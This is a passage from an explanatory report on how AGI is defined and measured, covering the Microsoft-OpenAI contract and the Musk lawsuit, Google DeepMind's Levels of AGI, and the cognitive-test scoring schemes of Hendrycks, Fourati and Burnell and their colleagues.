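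The conclusion is probably right. The new terms replaced the exclusive rights and tied the payments to a date, so AGI no longer affected either. The announcement doesn't cover the research rights or the limits on computing power, which had also depended on AGI. But OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needed to sell products. Brockman has since said no contractual trigger remains.

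The payments now end on a set date or when they reach a cap, and both companies can check either condition without agreeing on what AGI is. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to GeekWire. If the cap covers only future payments, OpenAI would reach it after another $190 billion in revenue at the 20% rate.

### GPT-4 in court

Musk, who runs a rival AI company, stood to benefit from a much lower threshold for AGI than Microsoft did. His first complaint, filed in a San Francisco court in February 2024, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore didn't cover it, and asked the court to rule so. The technology writer M.G. Siegler pointed out that at a trial, a jury would effectively have to define AGI, probably while knowing very little about the technology.

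Musk's argument that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the Charter's definition, which the contract shared. Even GPT-4o, a later model, would have slowed professionals down according to OpenAI's GDPval calculations, so it didn't outperform people at most valuable work. His argument would be stronger under a definition that required only generality, since GPT-4 could discuss almost any subject.

The lawsuit also meant that OpenAI needed GPT-4 not to count as AGI in 2024, because it had promised to exclude AGI from its license to Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, however, a verified AGI would have saved OpenAI money.

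Musk dropped the first case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court that August. In its answer, OpenAI (2025) described AGI, as part of a brief summary of its mission, as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans". This description leaves out both autonomy and paid work and, taken literally, would include a chess program.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, the day the companies announced their new agreement. By then the case was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity. Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", according to The Information, and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. Lawyers kept mentioning AGI because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the jury didn't have to decide what the term meant.

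On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory (Fortune, 2026), but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided OpenAI. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the trial ended without reaching the merits. The court therefore never ruled on what AGI means or whether GPT-4 had qualified.

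## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their scale for AGI in November 2023. One of them was Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier. They published a revised version at a machine learning conference in 2024. In the current text, from September 2025, the fourth of the five levels is called "Exceptional" instead of "Virtuoso".

### Nine earlier definitions

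Morris and colleagues started by comparing nine earlier ideas of AGI. Two of them depend partly on what happens inside the machine. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is a computer that really has a mind, and Gubrud's 1997 definition compares a system with the brain in complexity and speed. They consider Searle's idea impractical because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. They object to Gubrud's comparison with the brain because today's language models work well without learning the way people do.

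In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine's writing from another person's. Some language models already pass versions of the test, and it often shows how easy people are to fool.

Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, wanted a system that could *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a person can. The nine definitions also include the one in OpenAI's Charter. Gary Marcus asked for at least human-level flexibility and reliability, and proposed five tasks to test for them: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues think that failing some of these tasks might rule a system out as AGI, but that passing all five might not be enough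 to qualify it.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like that this is a long, complicated task in the real world, but they object that it is narrower than the Charter's definition and that a system aiming only at profit might do harm to get it. A system could also pass by luck. If it put the whole $100,000 on one bet that pays ten times the stake, at fair odds it would pass 10% of the time without any business sense.

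The last idea is that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could discuss so many subjects. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can write code or do maths but often makes mistakes isn't yet good enough to qualify.

### Six principles

From this comparison Morris and colleagues drew six principles that they think any definition of AGI should follow.

"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than processes. A system could therefore qualify without consciousness, feelings or a humanlike way of thinking, and it would not need the worries and predispositions that the 2007 book included in its description of AGI.

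"Levels of AGI" argues that a definition of AGI should include both generality and performance. A chess program is too narrow to qualify, however well it plays, and a chatbot that covers many subjects but is usually wrong performs too poorly.

"Levels of AGI" proposes judging AGI by cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognition means managing one's own thinking, for example by learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system with thousands of skills wouldn't qualify if it couldn't learn another one. Physical skills make a system more general but aren't required, so it wouldn't have to pass Marcus's kitchen test. In a footnote, Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work in its Charter either, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since the Charter was three years old by then.

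"Levels of AGI" argues that a system should qualify as AGI because of what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. This rules out definitions based on profits or on the number of jobs already replaced.

"Levels of AGI" says that test tasks should have "ecological validity", a term from psychology for how closely a test resembles real life. The tasks should also be ones people value, including for social or artistic reasons. This counts against tests that researchers choose mainly because a computer can mark them.

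Finally, Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should describe the path to AGI as well as the endpoint. They took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation. Unlike a single yes-or-no threshold, those levels let regulators and carmakers discuss cars that drive themselves only some of the time.

The principles sometimes conflict. DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, gets a rating of "Expert", two levels below "Superhuman", for the quality of its pictures. But Morris and colleagues think it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most users don't know how to write instructions that get the best results. Judging the system by its potential supports the "Expert" rating, but a benchmark that resembled real use, which they also want, would rate it "Competent".

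### The grid

The scale has five levels of performance above "No AI". Each level applies separately to narrow systems, which do a clearly limited set of tasks, and to general ones.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (2023 versions) |
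| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Virtuoso, now Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence; none in 2023 |

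From level 2 up, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The translation program from the town with 20 readers of Portuguese would be only Emerging at translation, because it is worse than all 20 of them. Morris and colleagues don't always apply this rule strictly. They justify DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people aren't skilled at drawing. They do describe their ratings as approximate.

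A general system's level is the highest one whose standard it meets on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform at a higher level on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. That rating is now out of date. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although such models still made mistakes on elementary questions.

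Level 5 may include abilities that no person has. Morris and colleagues give reading thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as examples. Rating a system with such abilities would not require percentiles of human performance.

### Autonomy as a separate choice

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a scale separate from the grid, also from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does a substantial piece of work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3 the person and the AI collaborate as equals. At level 4 the AI leads while the person gives guidance or does part of the task, and at level 5 it works on its own as an agent.

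Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from AGI level because a system's ability doesn't determine how much freedom people should give it. Even if a car could drive itself anywhere, learners would still need to practise under an examiner's watch, and some people would still enjoy driving. Similarly, one hospital ward could have an AI draft letters for a doctor to check, while the next ward let the same AI send them. Its AGI level would be the same in both wards, but the risks would differ. For AI as a tool, Morris and colleagues list risks such as people losing their skills. For AI as an agent, they list the concentration of power and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

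The scales are still connected, because better systems make more autonomy practical. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to become practical at about the Virtuoso level, but companies haven't waited for systems to reach it. In the Remote Labor Index tests, for example, agents attempted whole freelance projects on their own, but even the best usually failed. People can evidently give a system more freedom than its abilities justify, which is a good reason to measure autonomy and ability separately.

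OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, makes high autonomy part of its definition of AGI. A system that waited for approval at every step could therefore be Virtuoso AGI on Google DeepMind's scale but not AGI under the Charter.

### Where rival definitions fit

The several levels let Morris and colleagues accommodate definitions that contradict each other. They placed the claim that 2023 chatbots were AGI at the Emerging level. The definitions from Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman, and probably most others, fit best at Competent, while the Charter's matches Virtuoso. Two people who disagreed about whether ChatGPT was AGI could both be right if each specified a level.

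The Charter's placement is debatable. "Outperform humans" could mean doing better than a typical worker, which would put the threshold just above Competent. Morris and colleagues also expect job losses at the Expert level, as AI becomes able to replace people in more industries. If they are right, it is odd to place a definition about replacing labour one level above that.

Placing other definitions on the grid also leaves out parts of them. The Charter's definition loses its autonomy requirement and any physical work. Suleyman's test was a single long task, but Competent AGI requires decent performance on most cognitive tasks. A system that was very good at trading and poor at everything else might make the million dollars his test requires and still count as narrow.

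### One system, several ratings

The rating of a general system depends heavily on what "most tasks" means. Suppose testers compare an imaginary system with skilled adults on ten tasks and get these results:

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Solving algebra problems | 99 |
| Translating a business letter | 99 |
| Writing a short program | 95 |
| Summarising a report | 93 |
| Answering medical exam questions | 92 |
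| Drafting a contract | 91 |
| Planning a week of travel | 62 |
| Reading a complicated chart | 55 |
| Learning a new card game | 51 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 12 |

If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI, because it reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks. If it means nine in ten, the system is only Competent AGI, because it reaches at least the 50th percentile on nine tasks. If every task counts, it is Emerging AGI, assuming it is at least as good as an unskilled person at knowing when to ask for help.

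Changing the list of tasks can also change a system's ratings, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the testers split knowing when to ask for help into three tasks: noticing an unclear request, admitting ignorance, and checking with someone before doing anything irreversible. The system is at the 12th percentile on all three. There are now twelve tasks, and six is no longer more than half of them, so the first rating drops from Expert to Competent. Nine out of twelve is only 75%, so the second drops from Competent to Emerging.

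Morris and colleagues deliberately leave these choices open. They say the required share of tasks will probably be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "most tasks" in their own definition, and with their reference elsewhere to passing the "majority" of a benchmark. They also ask, without answering, whether some tasks should be compulsory. If knowing when to ask for help were one of them, the imaginary system would be rated Emerging under any of the rules.

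*Levels of AGI* doesn't propose a list of tasks or a benchmark, on the grounds that the work is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. In an interview published in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, Legg gave a simpler reason for the difficulty, which is that it is much easier to build a test for one specific thing, and generality is the opposite of that. Burnell and colleagues, who call the 2023 scale a first step, have since proposed a way to test the separate parts of cognition.

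In *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), other researchers use a stricter rule. They divide abilities into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system's score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only if its score in every family meets the threshold. If asking for help were its own family, the imaginary system's excellent algebra couldn't make up for its weakness there. The stricter rule removes the argument about what "most" means, but testers still have to choose the families and the tests.

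### Why failing is more informative than passing

Morris and colleagues say testers can show that a system hasn't reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Showing that it has reached a level is harder, because nobody can list everything a general system ought to be able to do, and there could always be another task that it would fail. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. If a system still passes, people can treat it as having reached the level for practical purposes, because any remaining failures are probably too unusual to matter.

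A short test can easily miss common failures. Suppose a system fails 5% of ordinary tasks. It would still get a perfect score about 36% of the time on a random test of 20 tasks, but less than 1% of the time on a test of 100.

If a system can reach a level without passing everything, one strange mistake can't disqualify it. A good doctor who can't read a map is still generally intelligent. To disqualify a system, the failures have to be ordinary, and there have to be more of them than the level allows. Morris and colleagues haven't said how many failures each level allows.

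### How Google DeepMind has used the scale

Google DeepMind's safety plans are the clearest use of the scale since 2023. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on level 4, a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and introduces the name "Exceptional" for it. The paper uses the level as an illustration, because different dangers depend on different abilities and won't all appear at once. The choice fits the 2023 paper, in which Morris and colleagues expected the most extreme risks to emerge at levels 4 and 5. Shah and colleagues leave new risks from superintelligence for later work.

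Legg has since described AGI in terms that don't match the five levels. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), whose notes link to the Levels paper, he distinguished "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as composing a symphony or developing a new scientific theory. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

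Minimal AGI is probably close to Competent AGI but covers fewer tasks. For tasks most people can do, such as following a story or planning a shopping trip, "skilled adults" means nearly everyone. Competent AGI might also have to draft a contract, which minimal AGI wouldn't have to do because most people can't.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, sets a much higher standard. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities that people have, "and I mean all". It would have to be able to come up with a theory like general relativity or invent a new kind of art, as Picasso did. In February 2026 he suggested a test, reported in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge from before about 1911 and see whether it could work out general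 relativity, as Einstein did a few years later.

Hassabis also wants AGI to have physical intelligence, including that of elite athletes. That contradicts his own laboratory's third principle. "All" is also much stricter than "most tasks". His AGI would have to match the best people in every field, which would put it between Virtuoso and Superhuman on the grid.

Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis replied that it wouldn't be, because some person has already done each of these things. To him, superintelligence means going beyond what a human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His reply holds for each ability separately, but no one person has ever had them all.

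In early 2026 Hassabis thought current systems were "nowhere near" this standard. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, and a few weeks later, according to Observer, he said five to eight. One thing he found missing was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its release. The 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues also requires the ability to learn new skills.

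Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published an overall rating for any model from 2025 or 2026. Morris and colleagues suggested that developers list a model's mix of levels in its documentation, but their September 2025 text still gives only the 2023 ratings. The consulting firm Forrester has called OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI", but this is not equivalent to Google DeepMind's level 2. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses the firm's own four-stage scale, on which a system is competent AGI if it is effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system effective in only one domain would be narrow AI on Google DeepMind's grid.

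### Objections to percentiles

A typical adult probably wouldn't qualify as Competent AGI on the grid. Most people can't read an X-ray, speak Portuguese or write a program, so they would do worse than skilled adults at most tasks on a broad list. It seems strange that nearly every human would fall short on a scale meant to capture human-level generality.

One reply is that AI will mostly compete with specialists. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers don't hire people at random, so a system that beats randomly chosen people isn't very interesting. This is a good argument about jobs, but Legg's minimal AGI seems to be a better standard for judging whether a machine has the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

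It is also unclear who counts as skilled. A chess program might beat more than 90% of the people who know the rules but lose to most club players, which would make it Expert against the first group and only Emerging against the second. A benchmark could settle this by specifying the comparison group for each task.

Percentiles also give only a rank, so they don't show how large or serious the differences are. Suppose nearly all pharmacists make between 10 and 12 mistakes in every 100,000 prescriptions. A system that makes only 9 mistakes would rank above almost all of them, even if one of its mistakes is fatal and theirs are harmless. Testers could give fatal mistakes more weight, as the principle of ecological validity suggests they should, but the rating would then depend on how much weight they chose.

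*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) starts from the same six principles but describes three stages without percentiles. Systems at the first stage match people on particular benchmarks, those at the second can replace people in many tasks, and those at the third can pursue even a vague goal and improve themselves without human help. Leaving out percentiles avoids the problems with ranking. However, the third stage makes autonomy part of the definition again, and it isn't clear how many tasks count as "many" at the second.

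The upper levels are also hard to measure. If testers recruit 100 skilled adults at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them belongs to the top 1%. They would need a much larger group to locate the 99th percentile reliably, and comparisons of professional work are slow, as GDPval showed. Existing player ratings make this easier for chess, but there is no worldwide ranking for tasks such as summarising reports. Estimating the 50th percentile takes far fewer people, so the scale should work best around the Competent level, where Morris and colleagues place most definitions of AGI.

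Finally, the people in the comparison may be using AI themselves. Morris and colleagues leave open whether to allow this but think it sometimes makes sense. For example, it may be fairer to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none. But if translators can use the system that testers are rating, most of them should do at least as well as it does alone, so the system could never be rated Superhuman. Testers could avoid this by allowing only tools from before a certain date, although the comparison would then become less realistic every year.

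## Scores built on tests of human cognition

Google DeepMind's 2023 levels did not specify which tasks a general system has to pass. Psychologists have spent more than a century choosing tasks to measure human intelligence, and two groups of AI researchers have borrowed from their work. One group gives an AI system a single score out of 100, while the other profiles its strengths and weaknesses.

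### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index. His 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the paper's AGI score.

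That theory, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of capital cities, and people who can picture a rotated cube also tend to be quick at mazes. A psychologist might conclude that one ability helps with words and capitals and another with cubes and mazes. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, though some psychologists criticize it.

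Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory and gave each one 10 points:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
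| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

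More than half of GPT-5's 57 points come from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where it earned 29 out of 30. It earned 28 out of 70 in the other seven domains. An earlier version of the paper gave it a total of 58.

These scores are for older models. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition also gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. The 57% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how close current systems are to AGI.

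### How a system earns points

Four of the ten points for reasoning are for induction, which means working out an unstated rule. Testers measure it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that require finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets of these puzzles private, so that a system is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Testers average the system's percentiles on the two sets. The system gets no points if its average is below the 50th percentile of people, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two from the 90th upwards. Testers do this once with pictures and once with descriptions in words, so the maximum is four.

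A system at the 86th percentile on one set and the 96th on the other would average 91 and earn two points. If it scored two percentiles lower on each, it would average 89 and earn one point.

To test long-term memory storage, a tester might give the system a phone number, let it have 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask for the number in a new session. The system isn't allowed to use outside tools such as internet search. Other tests use a limerick, a circuit diagram or the plot of a 3,000-word story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of this domain.

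Several of the rules make the score rather coarse. A system can get full marks for science without knowing any chemistry, because it needs to know only two of physics, chemistry and biology. It can get four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers) only if its hallucination rate on a set of factual questions is below 5%. A model that cut its rate from 40% to 6% would apparently gain no points, even though it would be far more useful.

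Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing one set of questions, because companies sometimes train their models on material very close to a known test. This lets testers switch to better questions later. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two people could therefore give the same system different totals.

Most well-educated adults probably wouldn't score 100%. By definition, nine out of ten people miss full marks on Raven's puzzles, the mathematics includes competition problems, and one of the visual tasks is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas they test, which is a higher standard than their one-sentence definition suggests.

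### Human-level and economy-level AI

Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is about human-level AI, not economy-level AI. They use "human-level" to mean having the abilities that one well-educated person often has. An economy also depends on specialised skills that most people don't have. A system could score 100% without the knowledge needed to set a broken wrist or value a pension fund, which most well-educated adults also lack.

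"A Definition of AGI" uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. This is closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, though the Charter only requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The paper also rejects profit as a test of AGI, because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

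A system can also lose points for lacking abilities that a job doesn't require. A company could replace its bookkeepers with a system that loses two points because it can't keep a beat or tell which of two notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### What an average assumes

GPT-5's total of 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, which are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10. Using a mean implies that strengths make up for gaps, so that ten points for mathematics fully offset ten missing points for memory.

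Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storing memories, and that this form of "amnesia" would severely limit it. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. For this reason they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is much stricter. It is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero in at least one domain, so its geometric mean is 0%. Using this mean assumes that no amount of skill in other domains can make up for one that is completely missing.

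A harmonic mean is also zero if any score is zero, and it penalises low scores even more heavily than the geometric mean. It is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The differences are easiest to see with only two domains:

| Scores in two domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
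| 100 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. All three means belong to one family. If a system has *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

M(*p*) = [ (*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower *p* is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati averages the mean over values of *p* from −1 to 1 and treats the result as a measure of how coherent a system's abilities are. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. The GPT-5 figure is based on earlier scores that added up to 58%, and the current scores give about 23%.

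This result depends on how zeros are handled. The formula breaks down when a score is zero and *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001. That is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of zero. The replacement is, as he says, too small to affect the other scores, but it has a large effect on the average. If he had used 0.01, the geometric mean of the current scores would be 39% and the coherence measure about 36%. Nobody could determine from GPT-5's behaviour which replacement value is right.

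The stricter averages are also very sensitive to small gains from a very low score. Suppose GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but the true geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. Fourati tried the same change on his own measure, as a guess at a future "GPT-6", and also found a large improvement. He considers this a strength, because fixing a serious weakness should count for a lot. Still, it seems odd that a small gain in memory could take a system from zero to more than halfway to AGI.

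To support his measure, Fourati compares it with other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% on his measure than to 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning questions, which is close to its 7% on his measure. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, each compared with a different benchmark, and because a score of 18% on a set of puzzles doesn't mean that a system is 18% of the way to general intelligence.

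Neither an arithmetic nor a geometric mean works well for people. Someone with a brain injury that prevents her from forming lasting memories may still read, argue and calculate as well as before. Her arithmetic mean might be 90%, which hides her inability to live alone, while her geometric mean would be zero, which is absurd. A list of her ten scores would be much more useful than either.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

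Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't combine their ten scores at all. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which they consider basic:

- perception, meaning taking in information from the senses or from text
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowing and controlling one's own thinking
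- executive functions, such as planning, resisting an impulse and switching to a new approach

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. Besides test scores, Burnell and colleagues relied on evidence such as brain imaging and studies of patients.

In their protocol, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, varying the format and including tasks that people find easy. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

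According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. They think a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. They say a system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further checks because no sample covers everything people can do. They don't call any of these profiles AGI, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose a threshold.

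Profiles also require some averaging. Testers combine many tasks into one score for reasoning, for example, even though a system could be excellent at logic and hopeless at analogies. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty may work better than a simple average. They also want every score to have a margin of error, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

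The profiles in their paper describe three imaginary systems. They didn't think existing benchmarks were good enough to test a real one, since many are public and their coverage has large gaps in areas such as attention and social cognition.

### The Kaggle contest

To fill some of these gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. From 17 March to 16 April 2026, anyone could submit a test of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Each of the five tracks had two prizes of $10,000, and the four best entries overall would get $25,000 each. Google DeepMind planned to announce the results on 1 June.

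*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple games that won a prize for executive functions. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes halfway through, so a good player may have to abandon a plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of one game on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and kept building after calling this "a critical mistake".

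Five people tried the games and found them easy. That suggests the models were failing at something simple, but Google DeepMind's protocol requires a large, representative sample. An individual test can also be narrow, as Turn Bench covers only part of one of the ten faculties.

The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* claims that one of the grand prizes went to an entry that people in the Kaggle community called "blatant AI slop". This is weak evidence about the quality of the contest. Even if an AI wrote the entry, the test could still be good, and trying it on people and models would show whether it is.

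### One system, two memory scores

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The second criticism seems fair. Some of the 100 points depend on human results, such as the percentiles for Raven's puzzles, but many depend on a fixed cut-off, such as 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics.

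The two frameworks also group abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give 30 of their 100 points to general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, while Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge as one part of memory. If the first framework combined those three subjects into one domain and weighted all domains equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 47%. The first framework also counts speed as one of its domains. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

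The biggest disagreement is probably about tools. Suppose an assistant can't store anything in its model but writes notes to a file after every conversation. Two days later, a user asks for a phone number, and the assistant finds the right one in its notes.

Burnell and colleagues judge a system together with its tools, so they would probably give the assistant credit, as long as the people in the comparison could take notes too. But they acknowledge that a history test, for example, no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet during the test.

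Hendrycks and colleagues would probably give it little or no credit. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Another example is putting an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model can't learn it. They argue that this is expensive and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that looking up facts in a database can't replace memory that becomes part of how a system thinks.

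People use notebooks and calendars too, and nobody considers a doctor less intelligent for keeping patient records. But the doctor also learns from her patients without deciding to, and after 20 years she notices things that were never in her notes. If the assistant's notes gave it the same kind of experience, it would matter little where it kept them. Asking it for a phone number can't test this. A better test would be whether it makes fewer mistakes in its second month on a job than in its first.

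### Whether the tests mean the same thing for machines

Both groups assume that we can learn something about machines from tests designed for people. A short test is useful in people largely because it predicts how well they will do at other tasks. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards will probably also be better than average at following a complicated argument. A simple computer program can repeat a million digits backwards and do nothing else, so we can't infer anything about its intelligence from its perfect score.

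Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning tests such as Raven's strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests, but that the correlation may not hold for AI. They therefore treat a Raven's score as a measure of abstract reasoning only, and give reasoning no more weight than the other domains.

This reply is sensible but incomplete, because the ten domains themselves come from patterns in human test results. If AI systems don't show the same patterns, it isn't clear why there should be ten domains, or why rhythm should belong with speech. Fourati's argument has a similar problem. One of his main reasons for penalising uneven scores is that people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at others, and that weak working memory holds back reasoning. These findings are about people, whereas GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning with only 4 for working memory and 0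 for storing new memories.

Some evidence suggests that AI abilities also rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, who found in 2024 that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used to train them. This could mean that models have something like general intelligence. It could also just mean that companies give their larger models more of everything, which improves unrelated abilities at the same time.

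A machine may also pass a test differently from a person, for example by remembering the puzzle from its training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking for this by rewording the questions.

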